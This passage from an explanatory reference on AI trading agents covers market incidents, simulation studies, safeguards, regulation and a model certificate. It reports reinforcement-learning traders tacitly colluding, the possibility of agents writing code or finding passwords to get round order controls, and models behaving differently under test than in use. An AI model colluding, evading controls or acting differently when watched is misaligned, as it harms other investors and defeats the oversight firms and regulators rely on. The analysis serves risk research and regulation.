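Order A ranks above order B because A arrived earlier. B ranks above order C because B is larger, and the pool ranked conditional orders by size before time. But C ranks above A because C arrived earlier, so none of the three can come first. Passmore's company, Imandra, makes software for such checks, and it found a circle of this kind in 0.04 seconds. Ignatovich and Passmore had not consulted UBS, and they warned that the public description was ambiguous. Their result applies to the rules as they read them and does not establish that the real system ranked any orders wrongly.

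All these proofs take the incoming orders as given. Garg and Sarswat's also take the arrival times as given, even if an exchange's equipment recorded them unfairly, and leave out more complicated order types such as iceberg orders, which display only part of their size. None of the proofs covers why traders send orders or whether enough of them will bid. An exchange with correct matching would still have matched orders to sell Accenture shares at a cent on May 6, 2010, if that was the only bid left.

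The checking program could have helped in other episodes, though. When a Berkshire Hathaway share traded at $185 in 2024, replaying the order records would have shown whether the exchange had skipped higher bids or had none. On January 24, 2023, comparing the NYSE's opening trades with the expected auction results would probably have exposed the missing auctions within seconds instead of 39 minutes, but the program would have needed an independent source for which auctions were due.

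### Limits and harm compared

In most of the episodes, harm occurred even though the limit held. Knight's position limit is the clearest exception, because no automatic control enforced it. The table lists the harm that occurred during each episode, and the missing variable was not always its only cause. The $1 trillion figure for the flash crash is Passmore's rough estimate of the temporary drop in share values.

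| Episode | Limit | Did it hold? | Missing variable | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010: the large seller | Sell 9% of recent volume | Yes | Volume created by its own sales | Contributed to a drop of about $1 trillion |
| Flash crash, 2010: trading firms | Stop trading after a large price move | Yes | Other firms stopping too | Shares sold for a cent; over 20,000 trades cancelled |
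| Knight, 2012 | $2 million position limit on one account | No | Shares already traded | Loss of over $460 million |
| US funds, August 2015 | Price bands | Mostly; 4,059 trades fell outside | Current prices of the funds' holdings | Some funds traded over 40% away from their holdings' value |
| China, January 2016 | Halt at a 5% fall, closure at 7% | Yes | Rush to sell before the closure | Market closed early on two days |
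| Citigroup, 2022 | $2 billion cap on each order | Yes | Total size of the basket | $1.4 billion sold by mistake; $48 million lost |
| NYSE, January 2023 | Price bands around the first trade | Yes | Whether the opening auction had taken place | 84 pauses; over 4,000 trades cancelled |

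## What do experiments show when AI trading agents interact?

To find out whether AI trading agents would sell at the same moment, researchers put many of them into one simulated market. The agents come in two kinds. Reinforcement-learning agents start without a strategy and learn one from the profits and losses of many thousands of decisions. Language-model agents read a description of the market and reason about what order to place. In the experiments so far, the reinforcement-learning agents often end up acting alike, which sometimes benefits them and sometimes harms them. Language-model agents can disagree about what others will do, but most of them sell when they read the same bad headline.

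### Collusion without communication

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market with a few speculators who know what an asset is worth. Noise traders buy and sell at random, and a third group of investors ignores news and buys more when the price is low. A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders and sets the price. The participants trade a new asset each period.

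Each speculator is a program that uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with an estimated value for every order size in every situation. A situation consists of the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. After each trade, the program moves one entry in the table toward the result of that trade. It usually picks the order size with the highest entry but sometimes picks at random, with random picks becoming less frequent as training goes on.

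An example with invented numbers shows what the speculators can gain by holding back. Suppose an asset is worth $112, its price starts at $100, and each share that either of two speculators buys raises the price by 4 cents.

| Shares bought by A and B | Price | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | $108 | $400 | $400 |
| 75 and 75 | $106 | $450 | $450 |
| 100 and 75 | $107 | $500 | $375 |

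Two speculators may each earn more when both buy 75 shares than when both buy 100, but each can earn more in the short run by buying 100. Economists would expect competition to push them back to 100. In the simulations, the programs acting as speculators instead settled on smaller orders and earned more than competing traders would, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate. Prices then reflected less of what the programs knew, and the market became less liquid.

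The programs reached this outcome in one of two ways. The first occurs when there is little random trading, so a large price move reveals that somebody placed a large order. The programs learn to trade gently after a moderate price move and aggressively after a large one. Gentle trading keeps price moves moderate, so the programs continue to trade gently. The aggressive response works as a punishment for any program that breaks the pattern, though no program intends it as one.

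When random trading is heavy, prices are too noisy for this, and the programs avoid large orders because of a flaw in how they learn. If an order of a given size happens to lose money, its entry in the table drops and the program stops using that size, so no later results correct the estimate. If the order happens to make money, the program keeps using that size and later results correct the estimate. This affects large orders more because their profits vary more. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

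Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while the Wharton paper's abstract rules out any agreement or intent. The objection to the word is fair, but other investors still get worse prices.

The objection about training is more serious. Yang (2025), in slides also titled *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, says the subject is what the algorithms do "at convergence", once their learning has stabilized. A real market may change long before then. Dou and colleagues accept that training such programs in a live market is impractical because learning is slow and experiments are costly, but reply that hedge funds train them in simulated markets first. However, programs that two firms train in separate simulators never practise against each other, so they would probably not learn the first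 pattern. The second pattern could still arise, because it requires only noise.

All the speculators also use the same algorithm with the same settings. An earlier version of the paper by Dou and colleagues says this helps collusion but is not necessary for it, and describes the experiments as a proof of concept.

### Learning to run from a sound fund

Q-learning agents can also settle on a pattern that hurts them. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper from the European Central Bank, simulated a mutual fund with 50 investors, 30 of them AI agents. Each agent chooses between redeeming its share now for 1 and staying invested. The fund has to sell assets at a discount to pay those who leave, which reduces what remains for the others. If W agents redeem, an investor who stays receives

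2θ · (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the fund's investments. With θ at 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody else redeems, 1.00 if 20 others do and 0.79 if all 29 do. The best choice therefore depends on the others. Below a θ of 0.5 it is always better to redeem, and above about 0.77 it is always better to stay.

After training for 500,000 episodes, the Q-learning agents all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. Anand and colleagues then added default risk by having the fund pay its full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the average return unchanged. With this change, the agents redeemed when θ was below about 0.85, which is well into the range where staying is better whatever the others do.

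The cause resembles the second kind of collusion. Suppose θ is 0.8 and everyone stays, so that staying pays 2 four times out of five, or 1.6 on average. After each default, an agent lowers its estimate of the payoff from staying by 10 percent. Five defaults in a row reduce the estimate from 1.6 to 0.94, below the guaranteed 1 from redeeming. The chance of such a streak is only about 1 in 3,000, but training is long enough for one to occur. The agent then redeems and, once it has almost stopped experimenting, has little chance to learn that staying was better. When the fund repaid 0.75 after a default instead of nothing, with the same average return, the agents stopped redeeming at a much lower θ.

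*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this "lose-lose" outcome with collusion, from which the agents profit. Both results come from programs that learn from their own experience and rarely retry an option they have dropped. The training's realism is again doubtful, since 500,000 episodes at one per trading day would take almost 2,000 years.

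The language-model agents were 30 copies of DeepSeek's R1 with identical prompts, run at a setting that minimizes randomness. Default risk hardly affected them because they compared average returns. But when θ was in the middle range, some redeemed and others stayed. According to their written reasoning, they split because some expected the others to stay, some expected them to redeem, and some assumed that either was equally likely or planned for the worst case. Only the first group stayed.

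When each copy instead received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ, their reasoning became more alike, and they all adopted a rule of redeeming if the estimate fell below some threshold. Fewer agents redeemed when the prompt described an abstract game instead of a fund. The experiment used a single model in only three rounds, so the exact shares that redeemed matter less than the finding that identical copies disagreed.

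### Language models that follow their instructions

Researchers can also use prompts to make copies of one model trade differently. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated stock market with an order book, dividends and several kinds of trader, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is now old. In each round, the agents saw recent prices, the order book and their own holdings, and then placed orders. They could not borrow money or sell shares they did not own. The number and mix of agents could vary.

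Lopez-Lira used a few sentences in the prompt to make an agent a value investor, a market maker or a momentum trader, who follows price trends. To test whether agents followed these instructions, he varied the price from a tenth of the share's value to three and a half times its value. Value investors bought below the share's value and sold above it, while momentum traders paid more attention to recent prices. The agents kept to their roles even when this lost them money. Depending on the mix of agents, prices moved toward the share's value, formed bubbles or reacted too slowly to news.

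Because agents follow their prompts, varied prompts can keep them trading differently. But if thousands of customers copy a popular prompt, their agents will all trade in much the same way.

Newer models don't necessarily make a market work better. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak et al., 2026) used AI agents to repeat a 1962 experiment with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, each knowing only its own limit price. In theory, each round should produce six trades at about $2, and the human traders of 1962 came close by the fifth round. Agents running on GPT-5.4 averaged between 2.2 and 3.8 trades a round, because they kept improving their own offers by a cent instead of accepting another trader's. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did best, with 91 percent of the possible gains in the last round. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agents traded at an average of $2.24 in that round, above the predicted price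 of about $2.

Clumsy bargaining can therefore produce prices above the competitive level, which makes collusion among language models harder to identify. The reluctance to accept an offer also matters for circuit breakers, which rely on buyers coming forward during a pause.

### Do shared models make agents move together?

One hypothesis is that agents built on the same few models will buy and sell together. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 market scenarios. They measured how strongly the models' responses were correlated after removing the part explained by the gap between price and value. The responses of more capable models were more strongly correlated. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so a firm could choose a different supplier and still get a similar trader.

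If the leftover part of each model's trading has variance σ² and the average correlation between models is ρ, the average over N models has variance

(1 − ρ) · σ² / N + ρ · σ²

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not. Ross and colleagues measured σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010. Ten such models together have a variance of about 0.011, compared with 0.002 if they were independent, and a thousand models would still have about 0.010.

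Agents that act alike can make prices more accurate. When Ross and colleagues replaced random traders in a simulated market with copies of one language model, prices followed the asset's value more closely. They then showed every agent eight comments claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When only language models were trading, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of a market of random traders. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the tendency to follow instructions that Lopez-Lira found may explain the result as much as similar reasoning does.

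The opposing hypothesis is that varied prompts and beliefs keep agents from behaving alike. The split among copies of DeepSeek R1 supports this. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes further support from an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025). Language models followed their own private information 61 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 percent for finance professionals, and were less likely to copy the crowd. According to the 2026 paper, no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents herd more under stress.

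Agents can sell together without copying anyone. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* gave GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash a position of 300 shares in a range of market conditions. Without a headline, the models behaved differently from one another. Luna never traded, DeepSeek usually sold a losing position after a 6 percent fall, and Gemini often bought when a price had dropped. They behaved most alike after an unsourced report that the company was under investigation, when many agents selling at once would do the most damage. Luna sold in 77 percent of these cases and the other two sold in all of them, nearly always the whole position.

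### How much variety helps

The same paper simulates a market for a single stock, worth $100 a share, with hundreds of agents that make decisions the way these models did. Each agent makes a decision every 240 seconds, roughly the time one open-source trading system needs to make one. Other traders buy below $100 and sell above it, and orders move the price more when it is volatile. The fake headline made the price fall by at least 5 percent in 2 percent of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92 percent of runs with 200, and every run with 300.

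Mixing the three models barely helped, since 200 agents still caused a crash in 92 percent of runs. Giving the DeepSeek agents five different investor personalities reduced the crash rate to 4 percent, but 400 agents still caused a crash in every run. Varying the interval between decisions from one to ten minutes across agents worked better, as 400 agents then caused a crash in only 13 percent of runs, though 600 did in 97 percent.

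Kohli (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, which simulates AI financial advisers serving many clients. The agents' opinions were so correlated that they amounted to about two independent investors, however many clients there were. Yet spreading clients across more AI providers did not reduce market-wide selling. Combining three other measures cut the worst selling by 63 percent: varying the settings of the agents' automatic risk rules, spreading their orders over time and capping their participation.

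Kohli's agents follow formulas and do not call a language model. Their opinions mostly shift money from one share to another, so it is not surprising that varied opinions did little to reduce market-wide selling. Still, both studies suggest that using a mix of models gives weak protection when the agents share news, risk rules and a schedule.

### Adding halts and limits

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* also tested safeguards in its simulated market. The table gives the deepest price fall in each run, averaged over 50 runs with 400 DeepSeek agents. The sale program is an ordinary large sale, and the outside crash is a larger sale that causes a fall like the one in 2010 even without any agents.

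| Safeguard | Fake headline | Sale program | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without safeguards | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange price bands and pauses (LULD) | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Second source required for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Limits on position and loss | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
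| Freeze and limits together | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The order freeze blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp price fall within one minute, without waiting for a language model to respond. The loss limit stops an agent from trading after it has lost 3 percent. When the researchers replaced this limit with a rule that sold the agent's position at the same loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. The sales lowered the price, which triggered more sales, as happened with portfolio insurance in 1987.

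The exchange never paused trading in 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, and a price falling steadily over that time can drop about 8 percent before it reaches the moving 5 percent band.

The freeze also caused false alarms, triggering an average of 0.6 times per calm hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with Gemini agents. A looser threshold reduced these false alarms and still prevented most of the damage.

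### Project Logos

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is building a simulated market with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank (*Project Logos*, 2026). The project will place language-model agents in this market as portfolio managers and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. The three institutions want to know how the agents interpret information, divide their capital and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less correlated.

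According to the poster for BIS's *Project Logos*, the project will also examine whether the agents amplify stress and which interventions change their behaviour. It will produce a working prototype and a report. The project's page, last updated on June 4, 2026, lists it as ongoing and gives no results. Because Logos studies how managers divide portfolios, it may reveal more about slow sell-offs than about crashes that last minutes.

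### What a simulation can establish

A simulation replaces z, everything that a safeguard's model leaves out, with factors that the simulation's designers chose to include. It can still refute a guarantee. If a loss rule is certified as safe for any number of agents, one simulated collapse that satisfies the certificate's assumptions disproves the claim. Researchers can also use a simulation to compare two safeguards under identical shocks, which they can't do with a real crash.

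These experiments cannot put an upper limit on the harm. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, headline crashes occurred in 93 percent of runs with 200 agents, but in none when the traders who buy below $100 were twice as active. These simulated traders never run out of money or leave the market, whereas many real firms left in 2010. Kohli estimates that AI advisers managing a tenth of the market would have deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points, but that figure depends on an assumed formula for how orders move prices.

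Language models bring some behaviour that the researchers did not write. In 10,003 live calls, GPT-5.6 Luna was given prices that its own copies had already moved, and the crashes matched those from the recorded decisions. The models may also remember past events. Gemini sold in 28 percent of cases when shown a 2013 hoax about an attack on Barack Obama, and it often recognized the hoax. When the researchers replaced his name with "the President", it sold in 96 percent. An agent can therefore look more careful in a replay of a famous crash than it would be in a new one.

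The simulated agents also had no information about the order freeze, because the prompts behind their recorded decisions described prices, news and positions but not the possibility of a halt. A magnet effect therefore could not appear, and the freeze may work less well once agents know about it. Researchers could test this by describing the freeze in the prompt and measuring whether the agents sell earlier.

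## What could a certificate for an AI trading agent truthfully claim?

Trading firms in the European Union already sign something close to a certificate. RTS 7, a regulation the European Commission adopted in 2016, requires trading venues to obtain it from a firm before the firm launches or substantially changes a trading algorithm. The firm must certify that it has tested the algorithm to avoid creating or adding to disorderly trading, and explain how it did the testing. A companion regulation, RTS 6, covers the firms themselves. Neither has separate rules for simple formulas and language models, so both apply to AI trading agents.

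The statement is ambitious because whether trading becomes disorderly depends on what every other trader does. The tests the two regulations prescribe are much narrower.

### What firms and venues test today

| Requirement | What it checks | Other firms' systems |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance test (RTS 6 and 7) | The firm's software works correctly with the venue's | Not covered |
| Tests before launch (RTS 6) | The algorithm does what the firm intends and keeps working under stress | Covered only if the firm simulates them |
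| Annual stress test (RTS 6) | The firm's systems cope with twice the peak message and trading volumes of the past six months | Present only as extra volume |
| Kill switch (RTS 6) | The firm can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders | Not covered |
| Annual self-assessment (RTS 6) | The firm's algorithms, controls and governance comply with the rules | Not covered |
| Test environment (RTS 7) | The algorithm copes with a simulated market, including disorderly conditions | Simulated |

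If a firm's busiest day in six months brought 10 million messages, its systems must cope with 20 million. Testing at that volume could reveal a tool like Knight's position monitor, which lagged when trading was heavy. But the extra messages don't react to the algorithm. In the earlier notation, z becomes a recording, so it can't show how other firms' programs would respond to u.

The venue's test environment comes closer, because it must imitate the live market as realistically as possible. But each firm chooses which scenarios to run, and its competitors don't have to connect their real programs at the same time.

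For the annual self-assessment, a firm's risk managers write a report and senior management approves it. This requires more than Knight's certification, which stated only that the firm had processes in place, but the firm is still assessing only itself. The UK kept both regulations when it left the EU. In 2025 the FCA reviewed the controls of firms that trade with their own money. It found that the quality of self-assessments varied and that some compliance staff lacked the technical knowledge to challenge the people who build the algorithms. The review examined each firm's own controls, so even a perfect result would not have shown how the firms' programs behave together.

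### The debate in 2026

In *Agents of change*, a speech to a European Central Bank forum on June 30, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) argued that it is no longer enough to ask whether firms use their models well, and that authorities also need to know whether the financial system can observe and contain what the models do. She raised the possibility of guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash. She presented this as a subject for research, not as a proposed rule. She also doubted that a person could realistically approve every action an agent takes.

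The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the UK financial system as a whole, discussed AI agents in November. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), the use of agents in systemically important functions still appears limited. But the committee judged that actions each firm intends can still be destabilizing in combination. It wants firms' controls to evolve as agents become more autonomous, and authorities to assess whether system-level safeguards are adequate. A week before the committee met, Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reported a blunter warning from committee member Jonathan Hall that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity.

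Advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, had already asked for stronger circuit breakers, labels on financial products that use AI, and rules that make AI providers and users bear some of the risk. Their report, *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), ranks the features of AI that could make a financial crisis more likely or worse. The difficulty of monitoring AI systems ranks first, the widespread use of similar models third and speed fifth.

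US regulators are at an earlier stage. On October 28 the CFTC held a public forum on autonomous agents in the markets it oversees. The agenda covered whether and how the agency's rules apply when an agent trades on someone's behalf, but included no proposal for a new rule (EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading*, 2026). The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for advice (Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*). He also asked who is accountable for an agent's actions, using the example of a refrigerator that stakes Ether, or locks up the cryptocurrency to earn a return (EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents*, 2026). If the refrigerator makes a bad trade, it isn't obvious whether its owner, its manufacturer or the developer of its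 software should pay.

There is a respectable case for leaving the rules as they are. A check that rejects oversized orders works the same way whether a person, a formula or a language model sent the order, and the firm is responsible in every case. Hall himself argued similarly in a 2024 speech giving his personal views. He said that trading algorithms need internal stop limits and human oversight with a kill switch, and that a manager who chooses a complex trading engine over a simpler one is responsible for any problem the difference causes (Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*). The Bank of England also expects firms' own risk management and existing supervision to reduce some of the risks from AI, including agents (*Financial Stability in Focus*). Supervisors already have expectations for how banks manage their models, and members of an expert group discussed how these apply to prompts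 as well as to the models themselves (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026).

This argument is convincing for limits on a single firm's orders and for deciding whom to blame afterwards. It is much weaker for the earlier example of 20 agents that sell at once, because each manager can have done the job properly and none is responsible for the total.

Many traders think the discussion is premature. They told St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, that the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships will keep people in the job for a while. Traders have an interest in believing this, but a UK survey from October partly supports them. Only 2 percent of the financial firms that responded had deployed agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*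 (2026). However, 22 percent had agents with conditional autonomy and 46 percent had agents that act within set limits. The survey covered financial services in general, so these agents may have little to do with trading. Still, firms already rely on limits to contain agents, and a certificate mainly describes such limits.

### Testing the agent or limiting its orders

A firm could base a certificate on tests of the agent itself. But Cecchetti and colleagues point out that a language model can give different answers to the same question. An agent that passes a test once may therefore fail it the next time.

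Repeating the test helps, but slowly. If an agent fails with probability p on each decision, the chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

p ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the firm can be 95 percent confident that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 decisions. An agent that decides once a minute makes 390 decisions in a US trading day, so at one failure per 1,000 it would fail on about a third of all days. To be equally confident that it fails on less than one day in 100, the firm needs about 117,000 trials without a failure, which would cost less than $12,000 at ten cents each. The main obstacle is that the trials also have to resemble the market in which the agent will trade, and nobody knows in advance what the next crash will look like.

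A pre-trade control avoids most of this problem because it only has to reject orders that would break a limit, which does not require predicting the agent's decisions.

### A model certificate

The template below is this reference's own, based on the episodes, theorems and experiments described so far, and no regulator has adopted it. It covers one agent that trades a single stock at about $50 a share. A claim is "provable" if it follows from the control's code and arithmetic, "testable" if people can look for failures but cannot rule them out, and "assumed" if the firm relies on it but cannot establish it.

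| Line | Example entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Variables bounded | Shares held plus open buy orders never exceed 30,000; the agent has $1.5 million and cannot borrow or sell short | Provable |
| Order paths covered | Every order goes through one control, and the agent has no other way to reach a market | Testable |
| Assumptions about others | While the agent sells, others sell at most 600,000 shares; each share sold lowers the price by at most $0.00001; trading stays open; exchanges do not cancel the agent's completed trades | Assumed |
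| Maximum size | At 30,000 shares, selling everything costs at most $100,000 | Provable if the assumptions about others hold |
| Warning signs | The control's share count differs from the exchange's; bids shrink below a set amount; the price falls sharply within a minute | Testable |
| Action on failure | The control cancels all open orders and blocks new ones until a person decides what to do | Testable; its effect on the market is assumed |
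| Expiry | The certificate ends when anyone changes the model, its prompt, its tools or its data | Testable if the firm runs the model itself; otherwise assumed |

The agent trades from a $1.5 million account because a cap on holdings does not limit repeated losses. An agent that buys 30,000 shares and sells them ten cents lower loses $3,000, and it can do the same again a minute later without exceeding the cap. If it cannot borrow or sell short, it can lose at most $1.5 million. This bound also depends on every order passing through the controls, so testers should try every desk, broker and connection the agent might use.

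The maximum size comes from the cost of selling while others sell too. If the agent holds Q shares, others sell S shares at a steady pace over the same period, and each share sold lowers the price by c, then selling everything costs the agent

c · Q · (Q + S) / 2

With Q at 30,000 and S at 600,000, the cost is $94,500, just within the limit of $100,000. If others sell 1.2 million shares, the cost rises to $184,500. To stay within the limit in that case, the agent could hold only about 16,400 shares. The arithmetic is easy to verify, but S depends on strangers' holdings and plans. The formula also covers only the effect of sales. If bad news lowers the price by $10 before the agent can act, it loses another $300,000 on 30,000 shares.

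Warning signs can't guarantee that the agent gets out before conditions become too bad for the assumptions to hold. By the time bids have shrunk, other traders may already be selling, and the agent still holds its shares. The certificate can therefore truthfully claim that the agent stops buying soon after a warning, but not that it gets out for less than $100,000. The firm also has to accept some false alarms, which it can count by running the warning signs on past data.

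The control stops the agent instead of selling its shares because automatic sales deepened the crash of 1987 and the simulated crashes. Stopping can also do harm because it removes bids, as the firms' pauses did in 2010. One agent stopping is unlikely to matter, but the certificate cannot establish how many others will stop in the same minute.

To enforce the expiry line, a firm that runs its own copy of a model can calculate a fingerprint of the model's files, a short code that changes if the files change, and have the control block orders when the fingerprint no longer matches. If the firm uses a model over the internet, it has to trust the provider to announce every change.

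The firm could then tell its customers and supervisors that the agent will never hold more than 30,000 shares or lose more than $1.5 million, provided that every order goes through the control and exchanges let its trades stand. It could also say that selling all the agent's shares will cost at most $100,000 if trading is open, others sell no more than 600,000 shares at the same time, and the market absorbs sales as well as the firm assumes. The firm could not truthfully claim that the agent is safe in a crash or that it will not contribute to one.

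### If the agent changes after certification

A certificate describes an agent as it was on one date. After that, the agent may learn from its own trades, store notes that influence later decisions, or run on a model that its provider has updated. Breeden warns that agents' objectives may also drift from the original goals.

The cap on holdings still works despite all of this because the control treats every order the same way, however the agent has changed. The weak point is the claim that the agent has no other way to reach a market. Knight's router could not look for a way around a control, but an agent that can write code and find passwords might, especially if the control keeps it from completing its task. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee concluded from recent incidents that as agents take on more complex tasks with less human involvement, they become more likely to act in ways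 their developers and users did not intend. It called for robust access controls, monitoring and testing by specialists such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

For the certificate, this means the control should run on machines the agent cannot reach, and its testers should have at least the agent's skills. They would need to repeat the test whenever the model becomes more capable, even if the control hasn't changed. Breeden also cites evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. That evidence undermines any line of the certificate that depends on the agent's behavior, but not one that depends only on the control.

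An update also resets the count of clean trials to zero. The 117,000 trials are evidence about the old version, and a small change to a prompt can alter many decisions. A firm can limit the damage from a new version by starting it with a cap of, say, 1,000 shares and raising the cap over several weeks. RTS 6 already requires firms to set limits on positions and orders before they launch an algorithm, so this would be a modest extension. The firm would earn less from a better model during those weeks, so it may be tempted to describe a large change as a small one.

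Updates to other firms' agents are harder to handle. If 50 firms use the same provider, one update can change all 50 agents overnight. A firm that has changed nothing may then be trading alongside agents that sell 2 million shares where they used to sell 600,000. Its certificate should expire, but the firm could not learn this from its own systems.

### If safe agents are unsafe together

An aggregate limit would cap the agents' combined holdings. If nobody else is selling, the cost of leaving stays within $100,000 as long as the agents together sell no more than about 666,000 shares, which allows for 22 agents holding 30,000 shares each. Someone who can see every agent's position has to track the total, and the clearing company is the natural candidate.

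When a 23rd agent applies, the clearing company can refuse it or lower everybody's cap. Refusal protects the firms that came first, but lowering the caps can do more damage. Making room for 40 agents would mean lowering each cap to about 22,360 shares, and the existing 22 agents would have to sell about 168,000 shares in total. If they all sold on the day the new caps took effect, they would cause a small version of the sell-off the caps were meant to prevent. It would be better to apply the lower caps only to new purchases and let holdings shrink through ordinary trading.

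An aggregate limit can also keep buyers out of the market, as some market makers' pre-trade controls did in August 2015. Agents at their caps would be unable to buy in a crash, when buyers are most needed. And the limit covers only agents in the scheme, so pension funds and small investors could still sell everything they own.

The market-wide safeguard that Breeden raised would instead act on a faulty model after trouble had started. To stop only the agents that run on that model, exchanges would have to know which orders come from them. Venues in the EU must already be able to identify the algorithm behind an order, but two firms can give different names to algorithms that use the same language model. The Financial Policy Committee wants similar traceability for consumers' agents, so that people can establish which agent acted, for whom and with what permissions. A register of trading agents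 would go further by recording the model behind each one, and firms would have to update it whenever they switched models.

Stopping one model's agents during a market fall helps if they are selling more than they are buying. If they supply 40 percent of the bids and only 10 percent of the sell orders, stopping them would make the fall worse. Halting all trading avoids this problem but also stops traders who had nothing to do with the fault. In either case, publishing the threshold might create a magnet effect, in which agents that know the rule rush to trade before the halt and push the market towards it.

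Stress tests could show how agents respond to one another before any of this is necessary. Breeden points to the Bank's experience with multi-round simulations, in which market participants learn how others have acted and then respond. In the example of the $50 stock, each of 20 agents holds 30,000 shares and sells 10,000 if the price has fallen 2 percent and the rest if it has fallen 5 percent. News lowers the price by $1.

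| Test | Sales after the news | Total fall | Further sales | Final fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 10,000 shares | 2.2% | None | 2.2% |
| 20 agents together | 200,000 shares | 6% | 400,000 shares | 14% |

The agent passes when a firm tests it alone, because its own sales move the price by only ten cents. In the joint test, the first round of sales takes the price past the second threshold, and everyone sells again. AI agents make such a test easier in one respect, because an authority can run a copy of an agent to see what it would do, whereas it has to ask a human fund manager.

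The Bank is working on this. It told Parliament in April that its tests would look for herding that could amplify a sell-off, and it rejected the criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, according to Bruce (2026), in *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*. Project Logos, its joint experiment using simulated portfolio managers, is part of this work. But Logos studies agents that researchers set up. Testing the market's real agents would be far more expensive, and firms would have to hand over copies of systems they regard as trade secrets. If each of the 20 agents changed once a month, one would change about every day and a half, so the results would go out of date almost immediately. The authority could limit retesting to large changes, but many small changes might add up to a large one.

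A long joint test could also teach separately trained agents undesirable behaviour by letting them practise against one another, which is how Dou and colleagues' programs learned to hold back their orders. The authority can prevent this by switching off the agents' learning during the test, but then it is testing agents that cannot adapt, unlike those in the real market.
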